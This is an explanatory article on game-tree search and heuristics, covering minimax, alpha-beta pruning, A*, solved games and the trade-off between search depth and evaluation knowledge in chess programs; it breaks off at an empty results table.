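# From Exhaustive Search to Simple Heuristics, and Where Search Ends

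## Search, heuristics and one small game played four ways

A decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do in a given situation. Some procedures work through what could happen next. A classic chess program, for example, lists the legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then the answers to those replies, and plays the move that turns out best. Other procedures go straight from the situation to the choice, as when a driver brakes at every red light without comparing possible outcomes. Many procedures mix the two.

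Search usually means generating several options or futures, evaluating them, and choosing based on the results. It is exhaustive if it follows every option to the end, except those it rules out by proof. A heuristic is a shortcut that usually helps but is not guaranteed to.

Much of this vocabulary goes back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they argued that problem solving is heuristic search, in which a system with limited time generates and tests candidate solutions, using knowledge of the problem to reach the promising ones early. The word "heuristic" is older and comes from a Greek verb for finding out. The mathematician George Pólya brought heuristic methods wide attention in 1945 with advice such as looking for an analogous problem, as Hertwig and Pachur recount in *Heuristics, History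 of* (2015).

### The basic terms

Most of the terms are easiest to learn on a small game. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The game is a standard classroom example. Ferguson begins a set of lecture notes in *Game Theory* with it, and the University of Maryland's *NIM Games* includes it as (1,2,3)-NIM.

A state, or position, is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In the counter game, the state is the number of counters left and whose turn it is. For chess, Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, included the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), the last move, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. A move turns one state into another, and one move by one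 player is a ply.

The tree of futures has the present state at its root and a branch for each legal move. Each resulting state branches in the same way until every line of play has ended. The average number of options at each step is the branching factor, written b. A tree that is d plies deep has roughly b^d lines, so the number of lines grows exponentially with depth. The counter game offers three options until fewer than three counters remain. Shannon estimated that chess has about 30, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities.

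An evaluation function estimates how good a position is without playing it out. For chess, Shannon suggested adding up the values of the pieces (nine for a queen, five for a rook and so on) and adjusting for features such as weak pawns. This estimate is rough and sometimes wrong, but a few games have an exact evaluation function.

A policy maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Shannon gave two deliberately bad policies for chess, which were to always play the first legal move on a numbered list or to pick a move from the list at random. A policy specifies what a player does but not how the player works it out. One way is to use a decision rule, which gives the choice directly from the present situation without comparing possible futures. Most decision rules are heuristics, though a few are supported by proofs. In *Policy function approximations (PFAs)*, the operations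 researcher Warren Powell groups lookup tables, formulas and neural networks together because each can map a state to a decision without solving an optimisation problem.

### Two uses of "heuristic"

A heuristic can guide a search by suggesting which branches to examine first or skip, or it can replace the search and supply the answer itself. Under Hertwig and Pachur's definition, which covers both uses, heuristics simplify a problem by ignoring some of the available information or searching only some of the possible solutions.

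The Logic Theorist, an early program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic, used heuristics to guide its search. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) gave it 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, and it proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each. They estimated that their main exhaustive alternative would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

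Psychologists often use "heuristic" to mean something that replaces search. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics as efficient cognitive processes that ignore part of the information. A shopper who buys the only brand with a familiar name is using a heuristic in this sense, without comparing anything.

A chess maxim such as "put rooks on open files" can be used within a search or instead of one. Shannon read most such maxims as claims about which positions are good. A program can add the maxim to its evaluation function and apply it at the end of each line it examines. A beginner can follow it without searching, by moving a rook to an open file.

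### Options, future states and information

People search through options, through future states and through information, and a procedure can do one of these without the others.

Newell and Simon's example of the equation AX + B = CX + D shows a search through options. One could try different numbers for X until one fits, which doesn't involve the future. In chess, the rules list the legal moves, and the difficulty is judging how good they are. Newell and Simon therefore describe the chess tree as a way to evaluate moves, whereas search in other problems produces candidate solutions.

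Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, distinguish the search for alternatives from the search for facts about them. They describe a doctor who must class a heart attack patient as high or low risk. The two options are fixed, so the doctor only has to decide which facts to look up. If the patient's systolic blood pressure is below 91, the doctor classes them as high risk without checking anything else. Otherwise the doctor checks the patient's age, and a patient under 62.5 is low risk. The doctor needs a third fact, whether the heart is beating abnormally fast, only for older patients. People could reasonably disagree about whether this doctor searched, because the doctor looked for information but imagined no future states.

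### Four ways to take one counter

The first player in the counter game should take one. At least four procedures lead to that move.

Procedure (a) builds the full tree. From a pile of n counters, a move leaves n − 1, n − 2 or n − 3, so the number of complete lines of play is L(n) = L(n − 1) + L(n − 2) + L(n − 3), starting from L(0) = 1, L(1) = 1 and L(2) = 2. A pile of four has 7 lines, a pile of ten has 274, and a pile of 21 has 223,317. For the pile of 21, the shortest line lasts seven plies, with both players always taking three, and the longest lasts 21.

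The player then works back from the ends. An empty pile is lost for whoever has to move, since the opponent has just taken the last counter. Any other state is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost state, and lost otherwise. Carrying these labels up to the root shows that taking one counter (a subtree of 121,415 lines) leaves the opponent in a lost state. Taking two (66,012 lines) or three (35,890) leaves the opponent a winning reply.

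Procedure (b) uses a stored table. The tree has 489,396 nodes, but the pile can have only 22 sizes, counting the empty one, so the same sizes recur often. A pile of ten, for example, appears in 504 different places. Each size needs to be labelled only once, and Ferguson does this from the smallest pile up, a method known as backward induction. With one, two or three counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four left, every move leaves the opponent one of those winning piles. With five, six or seven, the player wins by leaving four, and with eight, every move again leaves the opponent a winning pile. Filling in all 21 entries requires checking 60 moves. The player then looks up 21 and reads "take one".

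Shannon considered the same design for chess, a "dictionary" giving the correct move for every position, and noted that its entries could come from calculation or from a chess master. A player who copied the counter table from a friend would likewise play just as well without having calculated anything. Neither the full tree nor the dictionary is practical for chess, which Shannon estimated to have 10^120 lines of play and about 10^43 positions.

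Procedure (c) tries the three moves, which leave 20, 19 and 18 counters, and tests whether each result is a multiple of four. Only 20 is, so the player takes one. This is a search one ply deep with an exact evaluation function, if "search" is the right word, and the divisibility test replaces searching the tree beneath each move. Shannon described the same method for Nim, a related game with several piles. The test for Nim is whether every column contains an even number of ones when the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another. If so, the player about to move is in a losing position. A machine that played Nim perfectly already existed when Shannon wrote.

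Procedure (d) divides 21 by four and takes the remainder, which is one, without trying any moves or picturing later piles. The formula comes from solving the test in (c) for t, the number to take. The test requires n − t to be a multiple of four, and the only number from 0 to 3 that satisfies it is the remainder, n mod 4. If the remainder is zero, no winning move exists, and a player using any of the four procedures needs some convention, such as taking one.

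### Why the remainder works, and when it fails

The proof has three steps and follows Ferguson's general treatment of such games. First, the empty pile is a multiple of four, and the player facing it has lost. Second, taking one, two or three counters from any other multiple of four never leaves a multiple of four. Third, if a pile is not a multiple of four, its remainder on division by four is one, two or three, and taking that many counters leaves a multiple of four. So a player who once leaves a multiple of four can do so on every turn until the pile is empty. NZMaths, a New Zealand site for mathematics teaching, gives the reply to each move as a formula in which the player takes 4 − x after the opponent takes x. The opening move leaves 20 counters, which are removed in five rounds of four, and the first player takes the last one.

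The formula contains none of that reasoning, and it works only when the reasoning fits the game. Suppose that whoever takes the last counter loses. The piles to leave are then 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 21. With 22 counters, a player should take one, but the remainder rule gives two, which loses against correct play. Or suppose that the last counter wins but players may take one, three or four. Ferguson shows that the piles to leave are now those with remainder 0 or 2 after division by seven. With 22 counters, the right move is again to take one, but the remainder rule still gives two, which is now illegal.

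| Procedure | Work with 21 counters | Prepared beforehand | Change needed if players may take 1, 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Full tree | 223,317 lines of play | The rules of the game | A new list of legal moves |
| (b) Stored table | One lookup | 21 entries | Refill the table |
| (c) Try and test | Three moves, three tests | The test for a multiple of four | A new test, using division by seven |
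| (d) Remainder | One division | The formula | A new formula, since the winning take no longer always equals the remainder |

Searching the full tree takes by far the most computation to choose a move, while the remainder rule takes almost none. If the game's rules change, however, the full search is the easiest method to adapt, and the remainder rule has to be worked out again.

A subtler failure comes from leaving something out of the state. In the Thirty-one Game, which Ferguson sets as an exercise, players take turns turning over face-up cards, four each of the numbers one to six, and whoever pushes the total above 31 loses. If the cards were unlimited, this would be the same as taking one to six counters from a pile of 31, and the first player would win by opening with a 3 and then answering each card with the one that brings the pair to seven. That plan can fail here because it uses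 only the total, while the state also includes which cards are still face up. If the opponent keeps playing 4, the first player keeps answering with 3, and after the opponent's fourth 4 the total is 28 with no 3 left. The first player then loses a game that correct play would have won.

### Identical play, very different work

All four procedures compute the same policy for the counter game, given the same convention for lost piles. Exactly one of any four consecutive numbers is a multiple of four, so every winnable pile has exactly one winning take, which a perfect player must find. An observer who sees only the moves cannot tell the four players apart, however many games they play.

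Newell, Shaw and Simon knew the general objection that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process". They answered that a fully specified mechanism which produces the behaviour is still strong evidence, especially when no rival explanation is as fully specified. That was reasonable for proofs in logic in 1958, but it doesn't help with the counter game, because all four ways of playing are fully specified. They also had a better kind of evidence, since they could instruct the Logic Theorist to print the subproblems it worked on and the methods it tried, then compare that record with a person thinking aloud. A similar record would immediately distinguish the four counter players.

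It would not show which of them had searched. The changes from (a) to (d) are modest: merging the repeated positions, storing the results, replacing the tree below each move with a test, and then solving the test by arithmetic. Search does not obviously end at any one of these steps. The amount of computation is a poor guide to whether a method searches, since, as Newell and Simon point out, solving a linear programming problem (optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints) can take a great deal of computation without branching.

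The search may also have happened earlier, somewhere else. Newell and Simon discuss whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. One can try every arrangement, or notice that the missing squares are the same colour while every domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists. They suspected that the second solution still involves a search, but through ways of seeing the problem instead of through possible coverings. Likewise, someone had to discover that multiples of four matter before anyone could take a remainder.

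The same difficulty appears most plainly in Newell and Simon's equation, AX + B = CX + D. One can solve it by subtracting and dividing, without backtracking, but they still called this search, an unusual kind with a branching factor of one. If search requires comparing several options, solving the equation is just a calculation.

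## Exhaustive search and pruning that cannot change the answer

A player can solve the counter game by building its full tree, labeling every position won or lost, and carrying the labels up to the root. Minimax does the same with numbers, so it also covers draws and scores. One player, usually called Max, wants the final number to be as high as possible, and the other, Min, as low as possible. Marsland and Björnsson, in *From Minimax to Manhattan*, credit John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with proposing it in 1944 as a way to choose chess moves.

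### Minimax on a tree with nine leaves

Suppose Max has three moves, Min has three replies to each, and the game then ends with a score.

| Max's move | Scores after Min's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 7 | 3 |
| B | 2, 9, 6 | 2 |
| C | 8, 4, 1 | 1 |

Min will choose the lowest score in whichever row Max picks, so the three moves are worth 3, 2 and 1. Max plays A, the highest of these. The 9 in row B is the best score on the board, but Min would not choose it. In a deeper tree, the program takes the minimum wherever Min moves and the maximum wherever Max moves, until it has a value for the root.

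With b moves in every position, there are b^d positions at depth d. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) puts the average number of moves in a chess position at 35, a little above Shannon's figure. Six plies, or three moves by each side, then lead to 35^6 = 1,838,265,625 positions. The earlier levels together add only about 54 million, so researchers often measure a search by counting its leaves, the positions at the bottom. Memory is less of a problem because a program can search one line at a time, storing only that line and the best values so far.

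### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer while usually looking at fewer leaves. The program keeps two bounds. Alpha is the score Max can already guarantee, and beta is the score to which Min can already hold Max. Alpha starts at minus infinity and beta at plus infinity. When alpha reaches or exceeds beta, the program stops examining the current position and goes back up the tree.

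In the example, the program looks at all three replies to A and sets alpha to 3. The first reply to B scores 2, which lowers beta to 2 for that position. Beta is below alpha, so the program drops B without looking at the 9 or the 6. For C, the 8 and the 4 both leave beta above alpha, so the program must also look at the last reply, which scores 1. In total, it examines seven of the nine leaves.

The two leaves it skipped, 9 and 6, could not have changed Max's choice. Min can answer B with the reply that scores 2, so B is worth at most 2 whatever the other replies lead to, and Max still prefers A. The same reasoning applies with the players reversed. Once Max has a move that scores at least beta, Min will avoid that position because Min already has something at least as good elsewhere.

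Alpha-beta computes exactly the same value at the root as minimax. For positions whose search it cuts short, it finds only a bound on the value. If it stops at a depth limit and estimates the positions there, it returns the same answer as minimax with the same estimates, so errors in the estimates can make both wrong.

The saving depends heavily on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it examines C first, then B, then A, each move is better than the last, so it must examine all nine leaves. If it starts with A and tries Min's best reply first each time, it needs only five: all three leaves after A, the leaf worth 2 after B and the leaf worth 1 after C.

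### The smallest tree that proves the answer

Five is the minimum for this tree, and the general formula comes from asking what a proof of the root's value must contain. To show that Max can get at least 3, it is enough to choose one move for Max and check every reply by Min. To show that Max can get no more than 3, one must check every move by Max, but only one good reply to each. Each half of the proof branches on only one player's turns. In a tree d plies deep with Max to move, Min has ⌊d/2⌋ turns (d/2 rounded down) and Max has ⌈d/2⌉ (rounded up). The two halves share one leaf, where both players play their best moves, so the smallest number of leaves is

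b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1.

The Chessprogramming wiki credits this result to Michael Levin in 1961. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed it in their 1975 paper on alpha-beta. The tree that the result describes is called the minimal tree.

For b = 35 and d = 6, the formula gives 35³ + 35³ − 1 = 85,749 leaves, about 21,000 times fewer than the 1,838,265,625 for minimax. A perfectly ordered search to 12 plies examines only about twice as many leaves as minimax does for six. In the worst case, alpha-beta examines as many leaves as minimax.

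The number of leaves in the best case also grows unevenly with depth. It roughly doubles from five plies to six, from 44,099 to 85,749, but a seventh ply raises it eighteenfold, to 1,543,499. Most positions at the bottom of a five-ply minimal tree need only one further move searched, whereas at six plies about half need all 35 searched and the rest need one.

### How close real programs come

A program can reach the minimal tree only if it tries a good enough move first wherever a cut is possible. It doesn't know the good moves in advance, so it has to guess. Marsland and Björnsson describe several common rules for doing this in chess, such as trying captures early and prioritizing moves that worked well in other positions. Programs also use iterative deepening, which means searching to one ply, then two, then three, and so on, each time starting with the best move from the previous round.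 This often examines fewer positions in total than searching straight to the full depth, despite the repeated work.

These guesses were already very good by the early 1990s. Plaat and colleagues tested strong programs for chess, checkers and Othello on 20 positions each. In the parts of the tree that the programs searched deeply, the first move tried caused more than 90 to 95% of the cuts. Near the leaves, the rate fell to roughly 90% in chess and checkers and 75% in Othello. They also collected earlier measurements for four chess programs, whose trees were 1.2 to 2.2 times the minimal size.

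They also argued that this yardstick makes the programs look more efficient than they are. In real games, the number of available moves varies between positions, and two moves that both justify a cut can need very different amounts of work to check. In chess, a series of checks leaves the opponent few replies, so it may justify the cut with a much smaller tree than a quiet move would. In shallow tests, always choosing the smallest proof shrank the minimal tree by a factor of 1.16 in chess, 1.5 in Othello and between 4 and 5 in checkers. Finding the smallest proof required a nearly complete minimax search, so the method is impractical, but the figures show how much room for improvement remains.

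### Storing positions that recur

In chess, playing the same moves in a different order often leads to the same position. A program can store each result in a transposition table and look it up when the position comes up again, much as the player in the counter game merged the 504 appearances of a pile of ten. Each entry usually records the position's value, whether that value is exact or a bound, the search depth, and the best move.

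Plaat and colleagues found that merging repeated positions shrank the minimal tree by a factor of about four in chess at nine plies and about nine in checkers at 15 plies. The tree shrank less in Othello because one move can flip many pieces, so playing the same moves in a different order tends to give a different board.

Reusing a result is safe only if the stored position includes everything that affects the rest of the game. In the Thirty-one Game, the running total was not enough because it left out which cards remained. The problem is also serious in Go, where the positional superko rule forbids a player from recreating any earlier arrangement of the whole board. Two games can therefore reach the same board but allow different moves afterward, so a win in one may not be a win in the other.

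In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) worked out when a stored proof still holds in a new game. The main condition is that the winner must not need to create a board that has already occurred in that game. If the loser needed such a board, the proof still holds, because the loser just has one fewer option. Two further conditions cover moves that the old history had ruled out and stones captured earlier. Checking these conditions cut the search by a factor of about 6,000 compared with reusing a proof only when the set of earlier boards was identical. Their solver solved 5×5 Go in 16 minutes on six threads, while the previous best solver took 5.25 hours with six processes.

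The choice of repetition rule can change the answer. On a 4×7 Go board, Black wins all 28 points under the simpler rule that earlier solvers used, but only 12 under superko.

### Working backwards, and which games have been solved

A program can also start from finished games. In chess, it lists every checkmate with a given set of pieces, finds the positions from which a player can force one of them, and continues backwards until it has labelled every position. This method, called retrograde analysis, uses the same idea as filling in the counter table from the smallest pile up. A chess program that reaches one of the labelled positions can use the stored labels to play perfectly from there without searching.

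Complete tables exist for chess positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. According to *Op1*, a February 2026 post from the online chess site Lichess, public tables now also cover a large share of the eight-piece positions that arise in practice, and take up 63 tebibytes. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, the forum user syzygy described a program they had written that could in principle build the full eight-piece set on normal hardware, but said in May 2026 that this was unlikely before the end of 2030. No short formula like the remainder rule is available to replace these tables. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), a hand-built neural network for two chess endgames did not compress the solution into a circuit that a person could derive.

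*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) describes three senses in which a game can be solved. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result of perfect play from the starting position. A weak solution also gives a practical strategy that secures this result, and a strong solution gives the outcome from every position that could arise.

| Game | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Solved | The first player wins |
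| Checkers | Weakly solved in 2007 | Draw |
| Othello (8×8) | Weakly solved in 2023 | Draw |
| Chess | Unsolved | Complete tables for up to seven pieces |
| Go (19×19) | Unsolved | Exact values for many boards of up to 30 points |

Othello has around 10^28 possible positions, too many for Takizawa to label them all. Takizawa used Edax, a strong Othello program, to predict the scores of positions with 36 empty squares, and used the predictions to choose a set of positions that would together prove the result. A modified Edax then solved those positions with alpha-beta. Whenever an exact score contradicted its prediction, Takizawa updated the set and solved any missing positions. The predictions saved an enormous amount of work, but the proof doesn't rely on them.

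A strong solution doesn't always need a stored table. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) covers a small game with 15,765,750 possible deals. Its solver runs alpha-beta to the end of the game in about 0.4 milliseconds per position, so it can solve any position on demand.

### A* and estimates that never overshoot

Planning a route or solving a sliding puzzle involves no opponent, so a bound on what Min would allow is no help. What matters is the total cost of reaching a goal. A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, gives each state it reaches a score

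f = g + h,

where g is the cost of getting there from the start and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. A* repeatedly takes the unexamined state with the lowest f and adds the states that follow from it. It stops when the state it takes is a goal.

Suppose a driver can leave town through P, Q or R.

| Via | Cost so far (g) | Estimate to the goal (h) | Total (f) | True cost to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
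| P | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| R | 3 | 7 | 10 | 9 |

A* examines P first and finds a route to the goal that costs 9. It doesn't stop there, because Q has a lower score of 8. Examining Q gives a route that costs 8, and A* returns it. It never looks beyond R, because the estimate shows that any route through R costs at least 10.

That conclusion depends on h being admissible, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost. Straight-line distance is admissible for road travel because no road can be shorter than a straight line. If the estimate for Q were 6 instead of 4, Q would score 10, and A* would return the worse route through P.

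Until A* reaches the goal by an optimal route, some state on such a route is still waiting, and A* has already found an optimal way to that state. Its h does not overestimate the remaining cost, so its f is no higher than the cost of an optimal complete route. A* will therefore take that state before any goal it has reached by a worse route. A* must reconsider a state if it later finds a better way there, unless the estimate is also consistent, meaning that it never drops by more than the cost of the step from one state to the next.

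A* can run out of memory because it stores the states it reaches. *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening* (Korf, 1985) introduced a version now called IDA*, which follows one path at a time and abandons it when f passes a limit. If it finds no solution, it raises the limit and starts again. Korf used it to find optimal solutions to the Fifteen Puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 4×4 frame.

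### How much an estimate saves

Korf, Reid and Edelkamp (2001), in *Time complexity of iterative-deepening-A\**, found that a good estimate reduces the effective depth of an IDA\* search by a constant. It does not reduce the branching factor, as one might expect, by removing a share of the options at every step.

With steps that each cost 1 and a limit of c, IDA* expands a state at depth d only if its estimate is at most c − d. Let n(d) be the number of states at depth d in the full tree, and P(x) the share of states deep in the tree whose estimate is at most x. The expected number of expansions is then

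n(0)P(c) + n(1)P(c − 1) + … + n(c)P(0).

If n(d) is about b^d, this equals b^c × [P(0) + P(1)/b + P(2)/b² + …]. The estimate affects only the part in brackets, which hardly changes once c is large, so raising the limit by one still multiplies the work by b.

Take a tree with b = 2 in which half the states have an estimate of 2 and the rest an estimate of 4. The bracket is 0.3125, against 2 when every estimate is zero. The estimates therefore make the search 6.4 times smaller, as much as stopping about 2.7 levels earlier would, and this factor is the same whatever the length of the solution. Edelkamp, in *Prediction of Regular Search Tree Growth by Spectral Analysis*, therefore calls the heuristic "a bonus to the search depth". Edelkamp calculated a branching factor of about 3.24 for the Fifteen Puzzle, including moves that undo the previous one.

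A constant number of levels can still determine whether a problem is solvable in practice. Bonet and Hansen point out in *Heuristic Search for Planning under Uncertainty* that Rubik's Cube has 4.3 × 10^19 states, too many for exhaustive methods, yet heuristic search can find shortest solutions from any starting arrangement, usually by examining only a fraction of the states.

### When an almost perfect estimate is not enough

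The formula holds only for large limits, and it applies to IDA*, which may visit the same state many times. Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, studied A* when it recognises every repeated state and its estimate is never wrong by more than a small constant. Earlier work by Ira Pohl had suggested that the search would then grow only in proportion to the length of the solution, but Pohl assumed a single goal and only one path to each state. Common planning problems break the second assumption.

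A* must examine every state whose f is below the cost of the best solution, because any of them might lead to a lower-cost solution. In *Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, Wheeler Ruml therefore describes the heuristic in A* as "more about procrastination or pruning than guidance". This requirement becomes a problem when a vast number of states lie on solutions that are equally good, or nearly so.

In the Gripper problem, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. A person can see that the robot should take two balls at a time and that the order doesn't matter, but A* treats each set of balls already moved as a different state, and the number of sets doubles with every extra ball. With 16 balls, the best plan takes 47 steps. If the heuristic's estimate of the remaining steps is too low by just 1 everywhere except at the goal, where it is zero, A* must still examine 5,046,269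 states, half of all those reachable. If the estimate is too low by 3, A* must examine almost all 10 million, and the heuristic has practically no advantage over blind search.

Helmert and Röger proved similar results for an elevator collecting passengers and for a robot arm stacking blocks. To move the top block of a 15-block tower to the bottom, the search must examine more than 103 million states when the heuristic has an error of 1. These are worst cases, and their measurements on standard block-stacking tasks were less clear-cut. Gripper has only one task for each number of balls, so its average case is no easier than its worst case.

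Optimal planners spend most of their work proving that no shorter plan exists. Planners that accept any reasonable plan solved all 20 standard Gripper tasks in milliseconds, while two leading optimal planners solved at most eight. Helmert and Röger suggested changing which states the program counts as different. If it treats the balls as interchangeable, A* can solve Gripper in time that grows as a low power of the number of balls. Another approach handles large sets of states together, and heuristics have helped it even less. *When Perfect Is Not Good Enough* (Speck, Geißer and Mattmüller, 2020) reports that in such planners, blind search from both ends outperforms search with a heuristic.

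### Saving work without changing the answer

Errors in a heuristic that only decides what to examine first don't change the answer. Bad move ordering, for example, makes alpha-beta slower but doesn't affect the value it returns. A heuristic that rules options out has to meet a stricter standard, because its errors can change the result. In A*, a single overestimate of the remaining distance can make the search miss the best route. Chess programs often also drop moves on a guess, a practice Marsland and Björnsson call forward pruning, which can discard good lines.

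Kharma and Schintke's Go solver skips unpromising moves without risking a wrong result. When trying to prove a win for Black, it can ignore Black moves that almost never help, such as filling in Black's own safe points. If Black wins with fewer options, Black also wins with all of them. If the solver finds no win, it reports the result as unknown and searches again without skipping anything. On a 1×12 board this second search was necessary, because Black's win depended on one of the skipped moves.

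The same solver uses a small learned model to estimate who is likely to win, based on 14 features such as the number of stones. The estimate affects only the order of the search. Compared with a simpler hand-made estimate, it cut expansions by a factor of 2.8 and running time by a factor of 1.9. Since the solver settles a position only by proof, it would find the same values even if the model's weights were random.

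## Trading search depth against better evaluation

Chess is too large to search to the end, so a program has to stop partway down the tree and estimate how good each position is. It then carries the estimates up to the root by minimax, as if they were final scores, so a bad estimate can lead to a bad move. The programmer must decide where to stop the search and how much time to spend on each estimate.

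### Shannon's two strategies

In 1950 Shannon described two ways for a chess program to decide where to stop searching. A type A program examines every move to a fixed depth. A type B program examines only selected moves, follows forcing lines such as captures and checks further, and evaluates a position only once it has settled. Shannon thought type A would be slow and weak. Even at a microsecond per position, a search of three moves by each side would take more than 16 minutes.

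The early programs were selective and played poorly. Marsland and Björnsson recount that these programs expanded a few plausible moves in each position and often left out good ones. A program that tries every move can't overlook a reply within its search depth. Such programs displaced the selective ones once computers became faster and researchers understood alpha-beta better.

Programs later returned to selective search in a safer form. The most common method in the 1990s was the null move, in which the program skips its turn and searches the resulting position less deeply than usual. If the position is still good enough to justify a cut after the opponent gets a free move, some real move would almost certainly justify it too, so the program drops the branch. This reasoning fails in zugzwang, where every legal move worsens the position, so most programs turned the null move off in the endgame.

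### The horizon effect

Searching to a fixed depth not only misses distant events but can also lead a program to give up material to delay a loss it can't prevent. Suppose a program searches three plies (its own move, a reply and another move of its own) and counts only material. Its bishop, worth 3, is trapped, and an enemy knight can take it at any time. The program can also attack the enemy queen by pushing an undefended pawn, but the queen can take the pawn.

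| Program's move | What it sees within three plies | Its score | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet move | The knight takes the bishop | −3 | −3 |
| The pawn push | The queen takes the pawn | −1 | −4, once the bishop falls too |

The opponent has to deal with the threat to the queen first, so the loss of the bishop moves to the fourth ply, beyond the program's search depth. The program gives up a pawn without saving the bishop. If it has another such pawn, it may do the same on its next turn. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and chess master, named this the horizon effect in the 1970s.

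Stopping in the middle of an exchange causes similar errors. If a queen takes a defended pawn on the last ply, the program counts a pawn gained, even though the opponent can then take the queen. The usual remedy is quiescence search, which continues past the depth limit but considers only captures and sometimes other tactical moves, such as promotions. At each step, the player to move may also decline to capture and accept the current evaluation. These extra lines are usually short because captures run out.

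Quiescence search would correct the error in the bishop example, since it would find the knight's capture after the third ply and score the pawn push at −4. It wouldn't help if the opponent first needed a few quiet moves to reach the bishop, such as walking the king across the board. Programs therefore also search some forced lines, such as replies to check, one ply deeper than the rest.

### What a better evaluation costs

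A more careful evaluation takes longer, so a program with a fixed time per move searches less deeply. If each extra ply multiplies the work by B, an evaluation that makes the program k times slower reduces the search depth by log k / log B plies. In chess, alpha-beta with perfect move ordering lowers B to about the square root of 35, or 5.9. Halving the program's speed then reduces the depth by about 0.4 of a ply, and the program loses a full ply only when it becomes about six times slower.

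For a long time, programmers mostly chose speed over better evaluation. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, observed that the most successful chess programs searched as deeply as they could, even when that meant using a less accurate evaluation. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, while Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put the human rate at two a second.

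Jonathan Schaeffer had earlier tried to measure the value of chess knowledge by adding it to a program piece by piece. Schaeffer (1984) gave the first results, and Schaeffer and Marsland reported a fuller set in *The Utility of Expert Knowledge*. They divided the knowledge in the program Phoenix into eight routines, such as ones for king safety and control of the centre. Versions with different routines then played 20-game matches, always searching five plies. The two experiments, one adding knowledge and one removing it, took 1,120 games and more than six months of computing.

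The version with only the tactics routine was rated 1110, and the complete program was rated 1786. On the Elo scale used for chess, a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%. Almost half the gain came from one simple routine that rewarded space and mobility. The three routines with the most heuristics added the least, so knowledge also had diminishing returns.

Some knowledge made the program weaker. A version with tactics, mobility and centre control won 11.15 to 8.85 against the same version with a pawn-structure routine added, and removing that routine from the complete program often improved it. Schaeffer and Marsland suggested that Phoenix lacked the more basic knowledge needed to use the routine properly, or that they had written it badly. The value of a piece of knowledge also depends on what other knowledge the program has. The routine for pawn weaknesses was the most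 valuable one to keep in the full program, but it had mattered much less in a program with little other knowledge.

Because every version searched five plies, these matches don't account for the time the added knowledge takes to compute. Schaeffer and Marsland cited a value of about 250 points for an extra ply, which would make the 676 points from the added routines worth about 2.7 plies. By the formula above, the routines would have to slow the program more than a hundredfold to cancel that gain. This estimate is very rough, since 20 games measure a difference in strength poorly, but it suggests that the first pieces of knowledge added much more strength than the program lost by computing them.

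### Whether each extra ply is worth less

How the trade-off changes at greater depth depends on how much strength each additional ply adds. If every ply adds the same amount, a programmer can keep making the program stronger with faster hardware. If the gain shrinks, better evaluation knowledge eventually helps more than another ply.

*Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) places practical programs between two extremes. At one extreme, a player with perfect knowledge, like the one who takes the remainder in the counter game, needs no search. At the other, a player searches exhaustively and needs no heuristic knowledge. Junghanns and Schaeffer proposed a revised graph of the trade-off and supported it with experiments in chess, Othello and checkers, using a new measure called the "noisy oracle".

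Chess seemed to contradict Junghanns and Schaeffer's model. In 1982 Ken Thompson had played copies of the chess machine Belle against each other, with one searching a ply deeper, and found an average gain of 246 points per ply, with no sign of a decline between three and eight plies. Later experiments with other programs gave similar figures. Junghanns and Schaeffer argued that these results were misleading, and that the steady gain came from properties of chess and chess programs and did not reflect the underlying trade-off.

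In a companion paper, *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) noted that in chess the deeper program scored roughly 80% at each step, whereas in Othello and checkers the advantage shrank. They argued that it shrinks in chess too, but that programs searching up to nine plies still made enough mistakes to hide the effect. They also attributed the hidden effect to the unusual length of games between copies of a program.

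Searching deeper could help less at high depths even if it always reduced mistakes by the same ratio. Suppose a program makes a losing mistake every 20 moves and its deeper copy makes one every 30. In a 60-move game they make about three and two, so mistakes decide nearly every game. If the rates are instead one in 600 and one in 900, the ratio is the same, but about 85% of games contain no losing mistake by either side, so the deeper program's score falls towards half. At low depths, long games give the better player so many chances that its score hardly changes as both programs search deeper.

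Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, was not persuaded by their statistics and found the older experiments even less convincing. Thompson's matches had 20 games each. At 95% confidence, a score of 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true scoring rate from 56% to 94%, a range far too wide to show whether gains are steady or shrinking. Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games, and played 14,650 games between copies of Fritz 6, a strong commercial program.

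| Depths in plies | Deeper program's wins | Draws | Its score | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
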